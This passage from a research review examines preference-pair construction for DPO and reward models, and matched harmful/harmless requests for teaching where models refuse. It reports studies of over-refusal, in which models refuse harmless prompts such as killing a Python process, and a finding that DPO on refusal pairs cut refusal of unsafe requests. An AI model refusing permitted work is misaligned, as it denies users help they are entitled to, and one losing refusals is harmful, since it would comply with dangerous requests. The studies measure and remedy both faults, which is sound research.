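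In one example, a user supplied a table of five restaurants and asked how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" was to it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote that two of the five were in Paris and then, a line later, that three were. GPT-4 Turbo corrected "two" to "three" and kept the answer's outline. But it also removed a closing question and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so the two answers differ in more than accuracy.

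D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each, and tested it on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. They used both DPO and their own loss, APO-zero, which explicitly makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

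| Pair | Words in common | DPO, June edition | DPO, August edition | APO-zero, June edition | APO-zero, August edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Two answers by Llama, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Two answers by other models, already ranked | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
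| Llama's answer and a new answer by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The revisions produced the largest gain, but only with APO-zero. With plain DPO, the model learned more from pairs of its own answers. Those pairs also gave the better result on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges open-ended answers (7.6 points against 5.1 for the revisions, each with its most suitable loss).

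The best evidence for close wording comes from comparing the first row with the last. In both, Llama wrote the rejected answers and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen ones, yet the new answers made Llama worse. When Llama simply imitated the chosen answers, it gained 5.1 points on the August edition from the new ones and only 2.7 from the revisions, so the harm probably came from the comparison with the rejected answers, not from the quality of the new ones. GPT-4 Turbo's style separates the two answers in every pair with a new answer, and a model can reduce its loss by learning that style.

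Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn this argument into a score for each pair:

DCRM = (σ(Δ*r*) − 0.5) / (*e* + *p* + 1)

Here Δ*r* is the difference in quality between the two answers, according to a reward model. The edit distance *e* is the number of words or word fragments one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and *p* is the difference between the answers' log-probabilities. If Δ*r* is 1, the numerator is 0.23, so the score is 0.0023 when *e* = 60 and *p* = 39, and a fifth of that when *e* = 400 and *p* = 99. Two answers of equal quality score zero, even if they are nearly identical.

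Huang and Goyal trained models on many sets of pairs and found that a set's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the quality difference alone. In the worst sets, the preferred answer always came from Gemma-2-9B and the rejected one from Mistral-7B, because Gemma is the stronger model overall. Training on these pairs lowered Llama-3.2-1B's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%, and the trained models picked up stylistic habits that distinguished the two sources, such as using emojis.

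Those sets also differed in where their answers came from, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of closeness. Huang and Goyal came closer to isolating it in a second experiment. For each prompt, they took five of the model's own answers and picked the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the pair with the widest quality difference. For Llama-3.2-1B, this cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 and the quality difference by about 15%, yet the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate stayed at 22.4%.

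Closeness without a quality difference was nearly useless. When Huang and Goyal ignored quality and picked the closest pairs, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose only from 12.6% before training to 14.8%. Leaving edit distance out of the formula raised the win rate to 24.0%, but results on another test got worse.

Maths problems allow a more direct version of the idea, because a program can check the final answer. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a method called PACE, in which the model tries each problem twice. If only one attempt is right, the two attempts form a pair. If both are wrong, the model receives a failed attempt and the right answer, then writes a corrected solution. A filter strips the final answer from the correction and checks that the remaining reasoning leads to it. If so, the correction becomes the chosen answer and the failed attempt becomes the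 rejected one.

PACE raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five maths tests from 17.9% to 22.2%. The usual method, which samples 16 solutions per problem and pairs a right one with a wrong one, reached 20.7% and took about five times as long. Replacing PACE's failed attempts with random negatives lowered its score to 19.8%, so the close match between the two solutions mattered.

PACE's overall advantage is less impressive than it looks. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 57.5%, slightly below the 16-sample method's 57.8%. Ordinary pairs from two samples came within a point of PACE on all three main models. A large search can also make the chosen answers less reliable. When people checked solutions that an automatic checker had accepted, they judged 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts and 49% wrong where it had needed five to eight. Some of PACE's lead over the 16-sample method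 may therefore come from more reliable chosen answers rather than from closeness.

### The chosen answer matters more than the gap

Pan and colleagues argue that the rejected answer has a limited effect in general. Suppose chosen answers come from a distribution π<sub>w</sub> and rejected ones, independently, from π<sub>l</sub>. They prove that the model with the lowest DPO loss is

π<sub>DPO</sub>(*y* | *x*) ∝ [π<sub>w</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>l</sub>(*y* | *x*)]<sup>1/*β*</sup> π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)

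An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the model learns nothing. But once the distributions differ enough, making the rejected answers worse changes little. An absurd answer that is almost never chosen ends up with a very low probability whether it makes up 5% or 20% of the rejected answers.

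To test this, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of these answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.7% before training.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
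| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the chosen answer moved the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved it by only 2.9. In a further test, the researchers kept the chosen answers the same and picked worse rejected answers to widen the quality gap, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. The two changes differed in size, but per unit of reward, improving the chosen answer still helped about five to nine times as much as widening the gap.

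This is strong evidence against making rejected answers worse just to widen the gap. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of close wording, because the five answers came from several sources and even the best two may have shared few phrases. AlpacaEval also measures general answer quality, so a model could learn a more precise boundary from close pairs without its win rate changing much.

Pan and colleagues go further and show that, when the model keeps generating new rejected answers during training, DPO becomes nearly equivalent to imitating the chosen ones. In their experiment, imitation gave a win rate of 35.8% and this form of DPO gave 37.6%. In maths, however, Rao and colleagues found that imitating the corrected solutions without the failed attempts cut Llama's score to 11.0%, well below its starting score. Their model had to learn from its own corrections, whereas Pan's could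 copy answers much better than its own, so the rejected answer may matter more when the chosen one isn't worth copying in full. The benefit of plausible wrong solutions described in the previous section fits this explanation.

### Near ties and very hard pairs

Labels are less reliable when the two answers are close in quality. In the preference model above, a reward difference of 0.2 means a judge picks the better answer only 55% of the time. A wrongly ordered pair does the same kind of damage as a false negative in a search model, and DPO can make it worse. If the rest of the data teaches the model the right preference, the mislabelled pair's margin becomes negative, so DPO gives that pair more weight.

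Such pairs appear to be common. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a reward model to score both answers in every pair of five widely used public preference datasets. In four of the five, the scores matched the marked order in only 70–80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset of programming problems, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to spot.

Some of the disagreements must be mistakes by the reward model, but others probably reflect near ties. In HelpSteer, one of the four datasets, the score differences clustered around zero and many pairs were almost identical. Even in the programming dataset, some chosen answers contained the same working code as the rejected ones with extra comments, so training on those pairs teaches a model to write comments.

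Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the pairs whose order the reward model confirmed. It was 30% smaller than the best of the five originals but raised the average score over 14 tests from 54.0% to 56.0% for a Llama model and from 59.6% to 62.1% for a Qwen model. They also selected for clear prompts, good chosen answers and a useful mix of tasks, so reliable labels account for only part of the gain. Filtering on just one of these criteria was not enough.

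In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the value of pairs more directly by estimating each pair's influence. A pair has high influence when a training step on it changes the model in the same direction as a step on a separate validation set would. They sorted 5,000 pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each group.

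- On the low-influence pairs, the models got worse at telling chosen answers from rejected ones in the test data. Zhang and colleagues think many of these pairs were mislabelled or ambiguous.
- On the medium-influence pairs, the models improved steadily.
- On the high-influence pairs, the models improved at first and then overfitted, with ever larger margins on some test pairs and smaller ones on many others.

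Influence was related to difficulty, though it doesn't measure closeness. Difficult pairs, those with a low or negative DPO margin, tended to have low influence (the correlation was about 0.67 for one model), yet DPO gives these pairs the most weight. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs using two estimates of influence that take little compute. Training on the selected 50–64% of the data raised win rates by an average of 13.6% compared with training on all of it.

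They also found that a pair could help one model and harm another. A developer who reuses a public dataset therefore can't assume that its hard pairs will help a new model.

### When training makes the chosen answer less likely

Even a correctly labelled pair can backfire, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. Suppose *β* is 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −20 to −22, and that of the rejected answer falls from −21 to −30. The margin is then

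*m* = 0.1 × [(−22 + 20) − (−30 + 21)] = 0.1 × (−2 + 9) = 0.7

and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.403. By this measure training is going well, but the chosen answer is now only about a seventh as likely as before (e<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 0.135). The probability that both answers have lost must go to other answers, and nothing in the loss controls which.

Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This is often harmless, for instance when the probability moves to a rewording of the preferred answer. To find out when it does harm, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B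 to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Suppose each list contains just one number, which measures agreement and is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5. This is positive, so the push is towards agreement.

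If a training step moves the state by one unit in this direction, each word's log-probability changes by its own number, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

| Word | Probability before | Change in log-probability before rescaling | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | −1 | 0.52 |
| Never | 0.05 | −1.5 | 0.02 |
| Yes | 0.10 | +1 | 0.46 |

"No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now 28 times as likely, so the loss has fallen. But both words express disagreement, and subtracting one from the other removed most of that shared meaning. This left the difference in strength, and the easiest way to be less emphatic than "Never" is to move towards "Yes".

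Pan and colleagues prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. "Yes" did not appear in the pair, so this result can't describe a real network, where different answers depend on the same parameters.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the embeddings that the model computes as it reads each part of an answer. If *H*<sub>w</sub> and *H*<sub>l</sub> are the sums of these embeddings for the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

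CHES = *H*<sub>w</sub> · *H*<sub>l</sub> − ‖*H*<sub>w</sub>‖²

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, and the theory predicts that the chosen answer will lose more probability. To test this, the researchers trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. The probability of the chosen answers fell further as the score rose, and it increased in the groups with low scores.

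In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, edit distance did not predict displacement, although Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance cause it. This matters for near misses because two answers that differ by one word may or may not have similar representations inside the model. Length also affects the score, and in pairs with a high score, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

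The most worrying result is that preference training can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe requests, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained the models on the resulting pairs with DPO. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals and another model picked the better one. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another had made compliance more likely, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" had made "Yes" more likely.

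They compared three remedies:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.
- Adding a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer, as Pal and colleagues and others had proposed, also prevented the drop. It raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
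- Replacing the models' own answers with a varied set that people had labelled avoided displacement altogether.

The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers refused or both complied. The pairs it kept tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so the two answers were further apart in the respect that mattered.

APO-zero is a remedy of the second kind, because it explicitly raises the likelihood of the chosen answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues noticed that DPO made chosen answers more likely at first, then less likely. This may explain why their revised answers worked much better with APO-zero than with DPO on the June edition of their test, though the two methods scored less than a point apart on the August edition.

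### Changing one attribute at a time

Displacement is a problem for models that write answers. A reward model only scores answers, so lowering one answer's score doesn't force another's up. Close pairs should therefore be safer for training reward models, which developers can then use to rank a language model's answers or train on them.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested such a method, called Crome. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. Gemini then rewrote each existing answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing the rest as little as possible. The better answer in each pair, either the improved version or the original, became the chosen one.

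These pairs are near misses, and a model trained on them alone could still pick up irrelevant changes that accompany the edit. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, for example. Crome therefore adds pairs that count as ties. Most simply, it takes two existing answers and puts them under an unrelated question. If the question is about tax and both answers are about photosynthesis, neither is any use, so the reward model should not prefer the longer or better-written one. The loss for a tie is

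L<sub>tie</sub> = −½ [log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)]

where *d* is the difference between the two scores. It has its minimum of 0.693 at *d* = 0 and rises to 1.127 at *d* = 2 or −2. Ties do a similar job to the hard positives that stopped caption models from treating every edit as an error.

The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. All three models started from Gemma-2-9B. The middle row shows an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, so it is a better comparison than ordinary training.

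| Training | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM, an earlier method | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome's average gain over RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points, depending on the starting model and the type of reward model. On difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons. The quality of the edits mattered too, since the average gain in the setting shown above fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote them.

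Srivastava and colleagues also compared different kinds of ties. Adding any kind gave better results than using single-attribute edits alone. The unrelated-question ties did best on RewardBench. Ties in which the editor rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen one in substance, while keeping its original style, did best on a test that rewords answers or adds irrelevant text to them. Plain paraphrases are a riskier source of ties, because a language model that rewrites an answer may also change its quality.

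To see whether the better scores led to better answers, the researchers had Gemma-2-9B write 32 answers to each of 2,985 prompts and let each reward model pick one. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied. Crome's advantage grew with the number of answers to choose from, which suggests that it was less likely to pick answers that merely looked good.

### Which kind of closeness helps

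The evidence favours pairs with few irrelevant differences, a clear difference in quality and a reliable label. Suppose a developer wants the file agent to leave files alone while a program is using them. In a good pair, both runs would delete the same old caches and write the same report, but only one would check for running programs and skip the files in use. The runs are almost identical, but one is safe and the other may destroy someone's work, so any competent judge would prefer the safe one.

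In the earlier pair, one run deletes a single in-use file and the other deletes fifty. That pair is just as easy to rank, but neither run shows the behaviour the developer wants. Training could make the less harmful run more common, or it could make both rarer and some other behaviour more likely. Two safe runs that differ only in how politely they report the result are also a poor choice for teaching the agent what to delete.

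It is still unclear how close the wording should be once these conditions hold. A clean test would keep the chosen answers fixed and vary the wording and the quality of the rejected ones separately. Huang and Goyal's reselection experiment comes closest, but it also changed the chosen answers, which Pan and colleagues found have the largest effect.

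## Can matched harmful and harmless requests teach a model where to refuse?

A chatbot needs a precise boundary between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. Harmful requests are the positive examples of what to refuse, and a harmless request in alarming words, such as how to kill weeds, is a near miss. Developers can teach refusal without near misses by training a model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. The model learns to refuse harmful requests, but it tends to refuse harmless ones too.

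Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained LLaMA models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with between 100 and 2,000 refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 refusals made the models much safer without clearly harming their other answers. With 2,000, a model gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless test questions. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found the same problem in two later models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. After training on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals, both refused over 90% of harmful requests, but also over 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

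### How refusals spread

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, which contains the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a". If training always follows such phrases with a refusal, they become spurious features for refusal.

In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one "legally and securely". An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these rewrites before safety training and 100% after training on refusals alone. That figure may only show that a model trained on nothing but refusals refuses everything. A second run is better evidence because ordinary harmless examples received 80% of the training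 weight. This model was more likely to refuse harmless requests that closely resembled harmful training prompts. It refused 71.4% of the close rewrites but 45.4% of looser ones that dropped several details of the original.

Lu and colleagues explain the same effect through gradients. When a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt *x*, its probability of refusing another prompt *x′* changes roughly in proportion to a similarity measure:

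ΔP(refuse | *x′*) ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*)

*K* is large when the model's first words in reply to two prompts depend on its parameters in similar ways, so a training step that changes one reply also changes the other. Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes had a high *K*, and ordinary training did not lower it, so the model began refusing both kinds more often.

Lu and colleagues add an earlier training stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts, much as a search model separates right and wrong passages. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety. However, this stage used all 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which they also used as a test, so an improvement on XSTest would be weak evidence of improvement on new requests.

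### Tests built from lookalikes

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard small test of over-refusal. It contains 250 harmless questions of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games, and 200 harmful counterparts made by minimally editing those questions. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. For four of the types, each harmful prompt contrasts with two harmless ones.

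The first models tested erred in opposite directions. Llama 2, with its default system prompt, refused all the harmful questions but fully or partly refused 59.6% of the harmless ones, including one about where to buy a can of coke. An early Mistral model answered nearly every harmless question and most of the harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of harmless questions to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" regardless of what the sentence means. Hate-speech classifiers that flag any mention of a group make a similar mistake.

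Newer models soon scored well on XSTest, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts. A language model wrote 2,000 harmful seed examples in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five harmless prompts. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, and 80,000 prompts remained after this check. Among the 32 chatbots tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The chatbots seem to have differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they told harmful prompts from harmless ones.

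In a check against expert labels, the vote let through 16% of harmful prompts. Few of the rewrites were harmful, so Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the final prompts are harmful. But they also made a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused, and this selection probably concentrates the harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless, as hard-negative mining does. If 16 of 880 prompts were harmful, and models refused 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the others, a quarter of the refused prompts would be harmful. A model that correctly refused those would lose points.

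*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, in 44 categories. It includes both answers for training and a test set. One model makes a harmless prompt look more and more alarming until at least one of several other models refuses it. Further checks remove prompts that have become harmful. People reviewed the 1,100 test prompts. In 2025, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of them.

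### Political questions and political manipulation

These tests use a general idea of harm, but a developer may want to draw a boundary within one subject. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about the same politics. Where to draw this line is a policy choice. One of their "harmful" requests is for a condemnation of how Australia's border force carried out a refugee policy, and many chatbots would reasonably write one.

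About 40,000 manipulative requests were generated by dividing politics into subtopics and writing in the voices of 38 personas. Qwen3-8B was told to refuse them and wrote its own refusals, which a classifier called WildGuard checked. A single attempt failed for about 20% of requests, and repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that to 0.2%.

The strongest refusal-only run made four passes through these more complete data. Afterward, the model refused 84.8% of manipulative test requests, up from 9.5%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although it had trained only on politics. But it also refused 74% of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, up from 2%. Much of the apparent gain in general safety may therefore come from the model refusing almost anything that looks suspicious.

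To sharpen the boundary, the researchers built a generator that turns each harmful training prompt into two new requests on the same subject. One asks for facts, history or an explanation. The other asks for persuasion, propaganda or incitement, and is clearly objectionable in 40% of cases, borderline in 40% and mixed in the remaining 20%. For example, the border-force request is paired with a harmless one that asks what role the force played in the policy. The generator discards pairs that are malformed or off topic.

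The main comparison used only the harmless requests from the pairs, just under 5,000 in total. The refusal data already contained the harmful prompts the generator had started from.

Harmful and harmless examples also had different losses. Let *c*<sub>*t*</sub> be the request plus the answer up to word *t*, π the model in training and π<sub>0</sub> a frozen copy of the original model. For a harmful request with refusal *y*, the loss is ordinary imitation:

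L<sub>refuse</sub> = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log π(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *c*<sub>*t*</sub>)

For a harmless request, the loss measures how far the model has moved from the original, summed over every possible next word *v*:

L<sub>keep</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*v*</sub> π<sub>0</sub>(*v* | *c*<sub>*t*</sub>) log [π<sub>0</sub>(*v* | *c*<sub>*t*</sub>) / π(*v* | *c*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmless request with "The" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. If refusal training shifts these to 40% and 60%, the loss for that word rises from 0 to 0.55. The harmless examples therefore preserve the model's behaviour on those requests, rather than teaching new answers, while the refusals change it elsewhere. This works only if the original model already answered the harmless requests well.

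The comparison used the refusals from single attempts, again after four passes. The test contained 1,539 new pairs:

| Test requests | Refused without the harmless counterparts | Refused with them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful | 91.9% | 87.7% |

With the counterparts, the model answered about 443 more harmless requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues give no score for whole pairs, but these rates put contrast consistency between 59% and 67% without the counterparts and between 84% and 88% with them, so the boundary became more precise on this test.

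### What the political experiment leaves open

The result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Using a second random seed on three data mixtures changed the refusal rate for the harmless requests in matched pairs by at most 6.5 points, compared with a 28.8-point drop in the main test. In a similar comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 85.3% to 81.0%.

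The test pairs are a bigger weakness. The same generator made the training and test pairs, although the test pairs started from an older set of prompts. The researchers have not fully checked the two sets for near duplicates, and they used WildGuard both to verify the training refusals and to judge the test answers.

The requests in each pair also differ in more than harmfulness. In both examples that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is a command. If this is typical, a model could do well by answering questions and refusing commands. A fairer test would include harmless commands, such as to write a neutral summary, and harmful questions, such as how to manipulate voters. One of the two printed questions asks about the effects of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened, so the generator's factual questions can also rest on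 false premises.

No run added an equal number of harmless political requests that weren't paired with harmful ones. The other harmless data came from general requests or from prompts that only sounded dangerous. The improvement may come from training on 5,000 harmless political requests of any kind, rather than from matching them to harmful ones. A control could use 5,000 factual questions about political subjects that never appear in the refusals.

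A later checkpoint does show what the counterparts add to general harmless data. These are average percentages over two seeds after 12 passes:

| Training data | Harmful partners refused | Harmless partners refused | Unsafe answers on general tests | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 95.6 | 63.6 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| Refusals and general harmless requests | 89.8 | 31.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
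| Refusals, general harmless requests and political counterparts | 87.4 | 1.8 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

Training on general harmless requests nearly eliminated over-refusal on XSTest, but the model still refused almost a third of harmless political questions. The counterparts fixed most of the political errors. They don't seem to affect XSTest, where refusals stayed at 13.2% when they were added to otherwise matching data. The last two rows differ on XSTest probably because the general answers came from different sources. At an earlier checkpoint, replacing answers from another dataset with the model's own cut XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%.

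With either kind of harmless data, the rate of unsafe answers on the general tests returned most of the way to the untrained model's 26.3%. A developer who wants general safety as well as a political boundary would need to train for general safety directly.

López-Ávila and colleagues reduced XSTest refusals further with 11,955 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. However, ten of their 18 prompt types correspond to the ten types in XSTest, so the model had already seen the kinds of prompt it was tested on.

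### Lookalikes against ordinary harmless examples

Xue and colleagues come closer to the missing control, though their two sets of harmless examples differ in size. They trained two uncensored models on refusals and either about 22,000 general harmless examples or 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful training prompts. The table gives average percentages over five harmless tests and three harmful ones, recalculated from the individual scores.

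| Harmless training data | Llama 3, harmless refused | Llama 3, harmful not refused | Qwen2.5, harmless refused | Qwen2.5, harmful not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 6.5 | 83.4 | 3.9 | 85.5 |
| About 22,000 general examples | 89.6 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 0.3 |
| 248 rewrites | 28.5 | 4.4 | 28.5 | 3.2 |

The rewrites greatly reduced over-refusal with about a ninetieth of the data, but led to a few more harmful answers. This would be a very large gain in sample efficiency, but the comparison run, which used general examples, looks abnormal. Its Llama model refused 95.8% of school maths problems, which contain nothing alarming. The models that Lu and colleagues trained on a similar amount of general data answered most lookalikes. The training setup in the general run may have given the refusals too much influence. If so, the advantage of rewrites is smaller than the table suggests.

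The rewrites may also teach a new shortcut. If many of them contain words such as "legally", as the filing-cabinet example does, a model can learn to answer any request that includes such a word. Cui and colleagues noticed their generator also relied on "safe" and "legal", and told it to avoid them.

Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 FalseReject examples, which are harmless requests that look harmful, to 12,000 general examples. They used the combined data to train several models that had no earlier safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the share of harmless prompts that received a useful answer rose from 57.4% to 98.8% on FalseReject's own test, and from 44.6% to 64.7% on the hard part of OR-Bench. The smaller gain on OR-Bench suggests that the model partly learned what FalseReject prompts look like.

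When the general examples were reasoning problems, the model started with the opposite fault and answered nearly everything. It responded safely to only 17.1% of the harmful prompts in one test, but adding the lookalikes raised this to 100%. The added prompts were all meant to be harmless, but their answers explained which reading of the request was safe and which was not, helped with the safe one and warned about the other. The model could therefore learn about harmful requests from these answers too.

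Zhang and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A model could do well on both by answering every prompt partially and adding a warning, without deciding which requests were harmful.

### Combining refusals and lookalikes in a small dataset

*CoCoNot*, a 2024 dataset by Brahman and colleagues, was an early attempt to include both kinds of request in training data. It covers other subjects besides safety, and contains about 11,000 requests that a model should not simply fulfil and about 900 contrasting requests that it should.

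In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested LIS, a smaller and more balanced set of 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 harmless lookalikes. To choose the harmful prompts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They looked for features that were more common in safety data than in general data, then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new features per word, so that long prompts wouldn't dominate.

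For the other half, they took prompts from OR-Bench and had Gemini 3.0 Flash make them more alarming until a safety filter flagged them. Gemini also judged whether the altered prompts were still harmless. A professional reviewer approved 91% of a sample of 200.

The harmful half came from a dataset that includes jailbreaks, which are attempts to disguise a harmful request or talk a model out of refusing. A disguised request is a hard positive, so LIS contains difficult cases on both sides of the boundary. The table compares LIS with larger sets. It gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over six sets of prompts, and the percentage of over-refusals, averaged over five.

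| Training set | Examples | Llama 3.1, unsafe | Llama 3.1, over-refusal | Qwen3.5-9B, unsafe | Qwen3.5-9B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, harmful prompts only | 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, harmful prompts only | 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak, both kinds | 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |

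Li and colleagues conclude that LIS gives the best overall balance, but their combined score weights the two errors equally, and many developers would not. Qwen gave unsafe answers more than three times as often after training on LIS as after training on TRIDENT-Edge.

WildJailbreak is the fairer comparison because it also contains harmless lookalikes. LIS did at least as well on both averages with less than a hundredth of the examples. But its lead in over-refusal depends heavily on the FalseReject test, whose method inspired how Li and colleagues wrote their lookalikes. Without that test, Llama's average over-refusal is 32.0% with LIS and 23.5% with WildJailbreak. Qwen still does better with LIS (17.6% versus 21.5%).

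A further experiment kept the total at 2,400 examples and changed only the mixture. Llama trained on harmful prompts alone gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time and over-refused 56.5% of the time. With harmless lookalikes alone, those rates were 27.4% and 18.1%. With half of each, they were 4.4% and 27.7%. Replacing half the harmful prompts with lookalikes therefore cut over-refusal by about 29 points and added about two points of unsafe answers. Extra data can't explain the change, since the total was fixed.

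The researchers also varied the number of lookalikes while keeping the number of refusals at 1,200. On validation prompts from the same sources as the training data, over-refusal was 12.0% with no lookalikes, 4.0% with 600 and 1.4% with 1,200. The unsafe rate stayed between 0.9% and 1.5%. The first 600 lookalikes therefore produced most of the drop in over-refusal. However, these validation prompts were evidently much easier than the public tests.

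LIS does not show that matching helps, because its harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and no harmless prompt was a rewrite of a particular harmful one in the set. Li and colleagues had good results from using both kinds of prompts without pairing them. It would be useful to know whether 1,200 true counterfactual pairs could do better.

### Harmless categories in safety filters

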